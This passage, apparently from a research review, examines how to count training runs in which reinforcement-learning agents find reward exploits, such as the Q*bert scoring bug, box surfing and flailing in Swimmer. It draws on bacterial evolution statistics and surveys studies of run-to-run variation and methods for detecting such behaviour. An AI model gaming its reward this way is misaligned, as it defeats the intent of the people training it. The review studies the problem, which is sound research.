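Across 96 populations, that comes to about 28 events. About 21 populations would have had exactly one event, and three would have had two or more. The 17 to 35% interval for the frequency corresponds to 0.18 to 0.43 for $m$.

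A mutation that occurs early in a culture leaves many more descendants than one that occurs late. In the third citrate replay, one plate had 137 colonies of citrate users, and most of the other successful plates also had more than one. Counting colonies would have made a few early mutations look like many independent ones.

The method assumes that every culture has the same expected number of events. This is doubtful for lambda, because the bacteria evolved differently in different populations. Suppose that half the populations had no chance of evolving to use the receptor and the other half had an average of $r$ events. Then $P_0 = 0.5 + 0.5e^{-r} = 0.75$, which gives $r \approx 0.69$ and an overall average of 0.35 instead of 0.29. Such differences always make the method underestimate the average.

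Researchers must also detect every event or correct for missed ones, as *Variation in RNA Virus Mutation Rates across Host Cells* does for mutants. If each event has a probability $z$ of being detected, then $P_0 = e^{-zm}$, and the estimate becomes $m = -\ln(P_0)/z$. With $z = 0.5$, the lambda figure would double from 0.29 to 0.58. A virus that evolved to use the new receptor but died out before it could be detected would count as a missed event, so 0.29 is best read as the number of innovations that became established.

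The estimate becomes unreliable when almost all cultures or almost none have an event. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* (2025) uses the method only when between 20 and 80 of 90 cultures show none. Lenski's group had to work outside that range. In a separate test of clones that had evolved citrate use in the replays, 278 of 280 new cultures produced no citrate users. With an average of $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ cells per culture, the rate was

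$$\frac{-\ln(278/280)}{1.1\times10^{10}} \approx 6.5\times10^{-13}$$

per cell and generation, with a 95% interval that spans a factor of 30. For comparison, a typical mutation of a single DNA letter in *E. coli* occurs at a rate of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, some 750 times higher. Even after the prerequisites had evolved, the last step was extremely rare.

For the ancestor, the method gives only an upper limit because no culture had an event. A Poisson distribution with an average of three produces zero about 5% of the time, so the team divided three by the 8.4 trillion cells tested to get a limit of $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$.

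### What carries over to training runs

Saved copies of a network can serve the same purpose as frozen bacteria if they store everything that affects later training. Besides the network's parameters, this includes the opponents in self-play and the internal state of the learning algorithm.

Replays can show that an event was unusual, even if the original history alone might make it seem inevitable. In the citrate population, bacteria that could not use citrate coexisted with those that could for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, replayed this part of the experiment 20 times from frozen samples, and the extinction never recurred.

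The cloudy flask illustrates the risk of dismissing strange results. A team that restarts any training run with a suspiciously high score, assuming something has broken, may be deleting the runs that found an exploit. Keeping those runs, or at least recording why they ended, would help the team avoid undercounting the runs that found exploits.

Bacterial mutation rates cannot be used to estimate how often a neural network will try a given action. The zero-class method can turn a count of training runs into an average number of events, but that average can be used to predict longer runs only if the rate is constant. If the rate in the lambda experiment stayed constant, doubling its length would raise the frequency from 25% to $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%. In reinforcement learning, the rate changes as the agent learns, because the actions it tries depend on what earned reward before. An agent that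 has settled on a good strategy may almost stop trying anything else, so doubling the length of a run might add very few discoveries.

Populations of bacteria can also preserve alternatives that a single network cannot. The branch that eventually evolved citrate use lived alongside two others for more than 10,000 generations, so its prerequisites survived even though the branch had not taken over. The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug kept only one parameter vector from round to round, and PPO also updates a single set of parameters. If ordinary learning overwrites a prerequisite, no other copy of the network still has it. This might make exploits that require several unrewarded steps rarer in such runs than in large populations, but nobody has tested this by counting the same exploit under both kinds of algorithm.

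## What studies of run-to-run variation in deep reinforcement learning measured

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning have also repeated the same training many times, in one case 1,000, to find out how much of the difference in return between algorithms could be due to chance. None of the seven main studies, published between 2017 and 2023, counted the runs that found an exploit. A few describe odd behaviour, and some of the return distributions suggest that different runs may have learned different strategies.

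### Ten runs in two groups

The earliest of these studies, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), tested the algorithms TRPO and DDPG on two simulated bodies, the two-legged runner Half-Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The team changed one setting at a time and averaged five runs for each value. Using the best settings, they then trained ten runs that differed only in the random seed and divided them at random into two groups of five. For TRPO, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on Half-Cheetah (p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (p = 0.18).

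The Half-Cheetah result is the one mentioned earlier from the better-known paper by Henderson and colleagues, which gives the same p-value and the same test statistic to four decimal places. Islam and Henderson worked on both papers, which apparently describe the same ten runs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The p-value also makes the result look rarer than it is. It corresponds to a chance of 1 in 625, but there are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division, with the five best runs in one group, has a 1 in 126 chance of occurring at random. The practical warning still holds, because a researcher who presented the two groups as different algorithms could have reported a significant improvement.

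Islam and colleagues say little about how their agents behaved. They suggest that Hopper is harder to tune because it is "prone to quick failure modes", but they do not describe the failures or say how many runs had them.

Henderson and colleagues comment on behaviour in two tasks, including Swimmer, where flailing earns about 130 points. TRPO averaged 214 points there, with a 95% interval of 141 to 287. The interval could be this wide because some runs flailed and others swam, or because all five swam at different speeds.

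The other task, Hopper, pays a bonus for every step the agent stays up, so an agent can collect about 1,000 points just by staying up for all 1,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues write that DDPG "does exactly this". This cannot be true of every run, because DDPG's five runs averaged 1,632 points. The team linked to videos of the trained agents and urged others to show behaviour as well as returns, but did not count the runs that flailed or merely survived.

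Their review of seven earlier papers shows how few runs researchers usually did at the time. Five used between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best two to five runs. Reporting only the best runs would exaggerate how often a high-scoring exploit occurs. If one of 20 runs finds such an exploit and the paper shows only the best five, the exploit appears in one of the five reported runs.

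### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, showed that two groups of five runs can appear to differ in performance even when both use the same algorithm. They trained DDPG on Half-Cheetah in two groups of five, and the difference between the groups was significant on a standard test (p = 0.031).

To measure how often chance alone makes two groups of runs look different, researchers repeatedly drew pairs of groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. Any difference a test found between the groups was therefore a false alarm. With five runs per group, a t-test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a slightly higher one. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, had a rate of about 10%. Repeated draws are better evidence than a single split of ten runs because they measure how often false alarms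 occur.

Too few runs can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, which averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points over five runs each. They calculated that a test with five runs per variant would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time. With ten runs per variant, this fell to 19%, and the difference they measured was statistically significant. They advise using more runs than the calculated number, because small pilot studies tend to underestimate the variation.

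The same kind of calculation works for exploits. If a fraction $p_1$ of runs find an exploit under one setting and $p_2$ under another, a test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference with

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs per setting. To distinguish 10% from 30%, a researcher needs about 59 runs of each, and to distinguish 10% from 20%, about 196. The ten runs that were enough to compare average returns would be far too few.

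### Variation within and between trained agents

Most studies summarise each run by an average over several evaluation episodes. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, examined individual episodes. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten runs for each combination, and had each trained agent play its game 100 times.

In Q*bert, the agents trained with an algorithm called A2C had two clusters of scores, and each agent's games fell into both. The average of 2,425 points lay between the clusters, among the least common scores. Space Invaders also had two clusters, but only in the combined scores of different agents. Two training runs chosen at random would therefore tend to look alike in Q*bert but could look quite different in Space Invaders. Clary and colleagues did not investigate what the agents were doing in either cluster.

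Their Q*bert figures do give an indirect count of one exploit. The ten A2C agents played a total of 1,000 games, and their average score had a standard error of 54 points. If an agent had used the scoring bug to earn nearly a million points in even one game, the standard error would have been almost 1,000. So none of the ten agents can have done this, and the 95% interval for the share of A2C runs that end with such an agent is 0 to 31%. The agents might still have triggered the bug for fewer points if a shorter time limit ended their games.

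Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, turned the variation itself into something to compare. They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated bodies, and analysed existing data from four algorithms with five runs on each of 60 Atari games. Their measure of spread between runs is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their measure of risk is the average return of the worst runs:

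$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\bigr],$$

where $X$ is the final return of a run and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fail to exceed.

Good average performance and reliability did not always go together. The algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median returns on the simulated bodies, but SAC was more reliable during training. On Atari, the algorithm Rainbow had a higher median than IQN but was less reliable by many of the measures.

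These two measures are suited to studying runs that fail. They would not reveal a rare exploit with a very high return, because neither depends on how far the best runs are above the rest. If the best three of 30 runs had earned a million points each, both measures would be the same as if those runs had scored only slightly higher than the others.

### Published rankings with more runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits each agent to two to three hours of play. This produced 13,000 trained agents, each scored by its average return over 100 evaluation episodes.

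The team then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what other researchers might have reported. The published median scores were unreliable, and one algorithm that had appeared worse than another may be better. On this benchmark, a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Two sets of 100 runs from the same algorithm could still differ by 20%.

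Agarwal and colleagues also recalculated rankings on other benchmarks, using results from individual runs that the original researchers supplied. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently outperform the ones they had supposedly improved on. On the 16 games in Procgen, several published improvements had only a 50 to 70% probability of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

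The study does not describe the agents' strategies, even for unusually high scores. In the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Agarwal and colleagues mention this because such scores dominate an average across games. The agents may have found a loophole or may simply have played extremely well.

### Rare runs and odd behaviour

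Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give the fullest descriptions of odd behaviour in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments. They trained DQN, an algorithm known for playing Atari games, on several small tasks and found rare, severe failures in nearly all of them. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site until the time limit ended the episode. In Cliff World, some stayed in a corner forever, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time.

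Patterson and colleagues describe these as low-probability events but do not give a count for any of them. Jumping off the cliff brought a large penalty, so these agents had learned to do badly and had not found an exploit, which would earn reward.

They do give a frequency for another task, Puddle World, where about 5% of runs had very low returns. The chance that ten runs include none of these is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In their example, all ten runs did well, and four of the confidence intervals they tried missed the true average. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few.

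| Study | Runs per setting | What the team measured | What they recorded about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 5 or 10 | Average return | A remark on failures in Hopper |
| Henderson and colleagues | 5 or 10 | Average return | Flailing in Swimmer, survival in Hopper, videos |
| Colas and colleagues | 5 to 42 | Average return | Nothing |
| Clary and colleagues | 10 | Scores of 100 games per agent | Nothing |
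| Chan and colleagues | 5 or 30 | Spread and worst-case return | Nothing |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 100 | Scores across many games | Nothing |
| Patterson and colleagues | Up to 1,000 | Distribution of returns | Odd behaviours in two tasks |

Flailing in Swimmer comes closest to an exploit, because it earns a fairly good return without the intended behaviour. Henderson and colleagues ran each algorithm five times, so they could have counted the flailing agents by watching 20 short videos.

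### How many runs papers use now

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers usually did three to ten runs per task, and that five or fewer had become common after the field adopted Atari games as a benchmark. Five runs on each of some 50 games took more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Nobody seems to have published a similar overview for 2025 or 2026, but *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) still describes experiments with few runs as "common in practice".

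Several recent papers on language models report three runs per method or model variant. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with each of two methods, and *DAGent* (2026) trained each of six variants of a smaller model three times. Both report a success rate for each run, which many older papers did not, but success rates do not show whether the runs succeeded in the same way.

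*Why2Speak* (2026) also used three runs per reward but measured an aspect of behaviour it calls the dependence gap. With a reward for accuracy, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. A study with only one run could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the reward's effect, depending on the run.

Papers on smaller systems often use somewhat more runs. *CIG* (2026), which studies how agents explore, used five runs and the kind of intervals that Agarwal and colleagues had recommended, calling this the "community accepted way" to obtain significant results. Agarwal and colleagues designed these intervals for researchers who can do only a handful of runs. The intervals make comparisons of average scores more reliable, but they cannot reveal the details of an exploit that none of the five runs found.

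*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used ten runs for its main results and tested the effect of using 20. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared groups of runs trained on the same task. With five runs per group, tests found a difference in 20 of 60 comparisons, although the groups differed only by chance. With 15 runs per group, they found one in 10 of 60.

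*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts Chan and colleagues' measures to compare how consistently agents learn under different reward functions.

The gap between what statistics demands and what researchers do remains large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, calculates the runs needed to detect an improvement of $\Delta$ when scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of success, the usual formula is

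$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With the guide's measured standard deviation of five percentage points, detecting a five-point improvement takes 16 runs per method. Detecting a two-point improvement takes 99, and according to the guide, almost nobody runs that many.

### What clusters of returns can reveal

When an exploit earns much more than ordinary play, the runs that find it should form a separate cluster of high returns. Plotting every run's return can therefore alert researchers to an exploit they weren't looking for, as it would have with the Q*bert scores of the three evolution strategy runs.

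The clearest example of two clusters comes from the 1,000 runs that Patterson and colleagues trained on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Most agents ended with a return of about −450, but some reached about −250. The average was about −425, so if the two clusters are narrow, roughly one run in eight belongs to the better one. Patterson and colleagues do not say what those agents did differently, so they could have learned a better version of the same strategy or a different one.

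Colas and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their 42 Half-Cheetah runs, whose histogram "seems to reveal a bimodal distribution" (one with two peaks). They mention it because it breaks an assumption of the t-test, and they do not report watching an agent from each peak.

Two clusters of runs suggest two strategies but don't prove that there were two, because one cluster may contain runs that learned the task and the other runs that never got started. Chan and colleagues describe a related pattern over the course of training, with many returns near the starting level and many near the final one. Clusters of scores from individual games are even weaker evidence, because one agent can produce both clusters. The agent that exploited the Q*bert bug scored high or low depending on whether the trick worked.

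A single cluster does not show that all runs use the same strategy either. Suppose that two strategies are equally common and that the returns of each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The combined distribution has two peaks only if the average returns satisfy

$$|\mu_1-\mu_2| > 2\sigma.$$

In the Half-Cheetah experiments of Colas and colleagues, the standard deviation for one variant of DDPG was between about 1,000 and 1,450 points. If the returns from each of two strategies had a standard deviation of 1,000 points, their averages could differ by nearly 2,000 points and the combined returns could still look like those of a single strategy. Some exploits, such as those in the programming environments of *SimHack*, earn exactly the same reward as the intended behaviour, so no number of runs would distinguish them by return.

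Detecting clusters also takes enough runs. A single unusual run could be an outlier, so it takes at least about two to suggest a cluster. If one run in eight belongs to the smaller cluster, a set of five runs will include none from it about half the time. Ten runs will include at least two from it only 36% of the time, and 30 runs will do so 90% of the time.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) avoids much of this guesswork by measuring behaviour alongside return. It trained each of its agents 50 times on a simulated gene therapy task and plotted the final return of every run. For one algorithm, the runs formed a dense cluster of low returns and a broad spread of higher ones. The low-scoring agents rarely completed the sequence of steps that modifies the gene. At the end of training, 16 of the 50 runs completed it at most 15% of the time, which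 gives a 95% interval of 20 to 47% for the share of such runs. These runs had failed to learn a step, not found an exploit, but a researcher could count exploits the same way.

Where no such measure exists, researchers can at least use clusters of scores to choose which agents to watch. Agarwal and colleagues published the results of each run, with 100 runs for each of 130 combinations of game and algorithm, so anyone could search them for an unexpected group of high scores. If nobody saved the agents, researchers can recreate a suspicious run only when the same seed always gives the same result. This was true of *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, in which five runs with the same seed had identical learning curves, while five with different seeds varied widely.

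## Why these studies compared scores and not strategies

The researchers who studied run-to-run variation trained many thousands of agents but published little about them except their returns. Some papers explain why. For the rest, readers have to infer the reasons, and some plausible reasons turn out to be wrong.

### Reasons for measuring return

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether one algorithm beats another. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments evaluated performance. Return is the right measure for that purpose because the algorithms try to maximise it. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) calls such comparisons competitive testing and acknowledges that they show which algorithm worked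 well but not why.

This explains the choice well for studies that checked whether published improvements were real, but less well for studies of variation itself. Clary and colleagues argued that an average can misrepresent an agent, but they wanted researchers to publish the full distribution of scores instead. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They too recorded only return, although they were studying how much runs differ. They were partly motivated by the risk that an agent fails in the real world, and a low return usually indicates failure.

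Convenience probably mattered too, though this is mostly an inference. Games calculate their own scores, and researchers can put the scores of different games on a common scale, but no such scale exists for strategies.

However, scores are less comparable than they look. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that Atari agents often train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. An event worth 1,000 points then counts the same as one worth a single point, but researchers still report the unclipped score. Clipping could also change which exploits agents learn. A bug that gives a huge reward once would count for no more than a single point, while a bug that gives rewards repeatedly would still be worth learning. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards when they trained the agent that found the Q*bert bug.

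Strategies also take more work to measure than scores. Researchers have to define the strategy, write a program that detects it, and often watch the agents. Baker and colleagues expected that designing good behavioural statistics would become "difficult and costly" as environments grow. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) lists computing time, incompatible software and the need to rewrite the same analysis tools as obstacles to measuring behaviour.

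Watching the agents takes less time than it might seem. Such and colleagues stored 2,500 steps of play for each agent, which is just under three minutes if a step lasts four frames at 60 frames per second. Three runs of each of seven algorithms on 55 games come to 1,155 agents and about 53 hours of video. At the same length per agent, video of the 13,000 agents that Agarwal and colleagues trained would take about 600 hours to watch, but a sample would take far less.

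Agarwal and colleagues attribute the small number of runs in most papers to the amount of computation training requires. So few runs would make any estimate of an exploit's frequency imprecise, but they do not explain why nobody recorded strategies, since fewer runs are easier to watch. Very large experiments also measured only return. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and task, or about 37 million runs in total. An exploit found in one of every 10,000 runs on one of these tasks would have appeared about 33 times for each algorithm.

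Finally, researchers may regard an exploit as a bug in the environment. If they plan to fix it, they have little reason to count how many runs it appeared in. Baker and colleagues call such behaviours "unwanted" and suggest looking for ways to generate environments without them.

That may explain the missing counts for early versions of hide-and-seek, but it is a weak explanation for the studies of variation. Those studies used established benchmarks, where fixing a bug would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the Q*bert bug in place and presented its discovery as one of their contributions.

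### How averages treat a rare exploit

Suppose that nine of ten runs score 15,000 and the tenth finds a bug and scores 1,000,000. The mean is 113,500, which is far from the score of any run. The median is 15,000. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and is also 15,000 here. An exploit can raise the interquartile mean only if it appears in more than a quarter of the runs, and it can raise the median only if it appears in at least half.

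A reader can tell from the mean that something unusual may have happened, but not in how many runs, because ten runs that all scored 113,500 would have the same mean.

Confidence intervals do not solve the problem. A bootstrap interval comes from repeatedly drawing ten scores at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. The median changes only if the exploit run is drawn at least five times out of ten, which has a probability of 0.16%. The 95% interval for the median would therefore run from 15,000 to 15,000, as if there were no uncertainty. Tanaka and Mahmood make the general point that such intervals describe how well researchers know an average, not how much the runs differ.

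Measures of spread can also fail to show the exploit. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises 30 runs by their median and interquartile range. If the other runs scored about the same, seven of the 30 could find a bug worth a million points without noticeably changing either number. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, partly because a single extreme run can't distort it. With 100 runs, four could find the exploit without affecting this distance.

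Supporters of these summaries have a good defence. They designed them to resist outliers, because a single extraordinary score should not decide which of two algorithms is better. They also recommend showing more than one number. Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to publish the results of every run and to plot a performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each value $\tau$:

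$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$. For the ten runs above, the profile drops from 1 to 0.1 at 15,000 and stays there until 1,000,000, which is exactly the frequency of the exploit.

The profile is much less useful when it combines many games. With ten runs on each of 26 games, one exploit run changes the curve by at most 1/260, or about 0.4%, which is almost invisible. A separate profile for each game would solve this, but Tanaka and Mahmood object that their experiments would then need more than 100 plots.

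They instead draw the learning curve of every run faintly and highlight the curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. A run that found a high-scoring bug would stand out at the top, even though it would not affect any of the highlighted curves.

### When return misses the exploit entirely

In a competitive game such as hide-and-seek, even a complete list of returns may not reveal an exploit, because both teams keep adapting. Baker and colleagues call reward "an insufficient evaluation metric in multi-agent settings" for this reason. The hiders' reward, for example, kept falling even after they learned to defend against box surfing. The researchers think this was because one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box.

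Baker and colleagues proposed testing the agents on other tasks instead, such as remembering a starting position or building a shelter around a cylinder. They further trained agents from each of the six stages on five such tasks. Performance on the tasks that involved moving objects was unrelated to the stage an agent had reached. These tests measure general abilities, so they would not show whether a run had discovered box surfing.

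### Ways to compare behaviour across runs

Several methods do record what agents do. They differ most in whether a researcher has to know about an exploit before looking for it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Could it find an exploit nobody had defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counter | Recorded play and a rule for one event | How often each run triggers the event | No |
| Object statistics | Positions and states of objects | Curves over the course of training | Only as an unexplained change |
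| Video grid | Recordings of each run | Clips side by side | Yes, if a viewer notices it |
| Map of game states | The game's memory at each moment | A map of the situations each run reached | Yes, as a region that few runs visit |
| Behaviour descriptors | A few measurements chosen by the designer | A category for each solution | Only if it changes those measurements |
| Clustering | Recorded play or network activity | Groups of similar behaviour | Possibly, but a person has to interpret the groups |
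| Playstyle measures | Screens and actions | The distance or similarity between agents | Depends on how they treat states that only one agent reaches |
| Policy divergence | Trained networks and the states they visit | How much their choices of action differ | It could flag an unusual run without explaining it |
| Altered environment | A trained agent and a modified game | The change in score | Yes, if the change disables the exploit |

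Event counters are the most precise option once a researcher knows what to count. The counter in the gene therapy study (*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*) and the program that labelled cheating in the *SimHack* experiments both checked for behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance.

Collecting object statistics, as Baker and colleagues did, takes less foresight, but the statistics are harder to interpret. When box surfing appeared, box movement increased only slightly, so a researcher who did not know about surfing would have had little reason to investigate.

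Such and colleagues' Atari Zoo is a public collection of trained agents with software for comparing them. The software can show videos in a grid, with algorithms along one side and separate runs along the other. In Seaquest, the videos showed that three quite different algorithms had learned the same mediocre strategy.

The software can also map the game situations that agents reach. An Atari console has only 1,024 bits of memory, which contain the full state of the game and mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. A technique called t-SNE plots each memory state as a point on a flat map and is designed to place similar states close together. Clicking on a point brings up the corresponding screen.

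An agent using the Q*bert bug would probably occupy a region that the other runs never reached, and clicking on it would show the blinking cubes. But an agent that had only reached a later level would also occupy a new region, so someone would still have to watch the play to tell the two apart. The stored play could also end before the exploit begins.

**Behaviour descriptors** come from quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms that look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. MAP-Elites, which found the robot's elbow walk, is one of them. Researchers could also use descriptors to sort the finished agents from ordinary training runs into categories.

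The elbow walk stood out because the descriptor measured the feet's contact with the ground, which walking on elbows changed. In Q*bert, a descriptor that recorded only the number of completed levels would group the agent that exploited the scoring bug with one that died on level two.

A clustering program groups similar stretches of behaviour without labels, and people then decide what each group means. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applied this to the internal activity of a network trained on Mountain Car. One group contained moments when the car switched direction. The researchers suspected that the network had misunderstood this part of the task, and they supported this by changing its behaviour at those moments. Clustering had led them to a mistake they had not defined beforehand.

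This approach is hard to extend across runs because each network develops its own internal representation, as Such and colleagues note. Clustering recorded play avoids that problem, but the clusters' labels can be unreliable. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), an attempt to reproduce earlier work, found that refilling oxygen was the only named behaviour in Seaquest with a strong link to a cluster, while the other behaviours remained unclear.

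**Playstyle measures.** Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, compare agents without anyone defining a style. Their program learns to group similar screens into states, then checks how differently two agents act in the states they share. In its simplest form, the distance between agents $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}W_2\bigl(\pi_A(s),\pi_B(s)\bigr),$$

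where $S$ is the set of shared states, $\pi_A(s)$ and $\pi_B(s)$ are the agents' action probabilities in state $s$, and $W_2$ measures how much one set of probabilities would have to change to become the other.

The team tested the measure on 20 agents per Atari game, from five runs of each of four algorithms. Given a new sample of Q*bert play, it identified the right agent 94.58% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The measure could therefore usually distinguish even runs that differed only by chance. However, the differences could be small habits rather than separate strategies, and Atari games contain little randomness, which makes an agent's play easier to recognise.

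The measure compares agents only in states they both visit, which is a serious weakness when an exploit is rare. If only one agent reaches the blinking cubes in Q*bert, the measure ignores everything it does there. The program also drops states that either agent visits only once. An agent that played like the others until it triggered the bug could therefore look almost the same as them.

*Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) reduces this weakness by also including states that only one agent visits. It also counts different behaviours, treating a recording as new if it is not similar enough to any earlier one. This comes close to an automatic search for undefined exploits, although it would also flag harmless differences.

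Their test identified agents from fewer than 512 pairs of screens and actions, which is less than half an episode. That is enough to recognise a style, but a search for exploits should use whole episodes. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the 20-agent test and recommends the original distance for general use, but recognising agents is a different task from finding exploits.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The changes should make the games easier, but scores generally fell, which suggests that the agents had learned shortcuts that worked only in the original versions. A drop in score can show that a shortcut exists even if nobody had thought of it, but it does not identify the shortcut. The main results are interquartile means over three trained agents, so they do not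 show whether only one of them relied on a particular shortcut.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measure how much separately trained agents differ in their choice of actions. They compare the action probabilities of every pair of runs in states that the agents visit, then average the results. On a simulated running task, one agent began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. The researchers chose this task partly because the agents performed well on it, so good returns had concealed these differences.

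The average over pairs of runs is a poor way to find one unusual run. If one of ten runs uses an exploit, it appears in only nine of the 45 pairs, and the other pairs may differ a lot for harmless reasons. A table of all 45 values would be more useful, since an unusual run might have high values in all nine of its pairs.

Hussing and colleagues wanted to make runs more alike, and their training method reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100. If the method also affects whether agents discover an exploit, it could push the share of runs that find it towards 0% or 100%. A team could then predict other runs much better from a single run, but could no longer count on an extra run to reveal a loophole that the first had missed.
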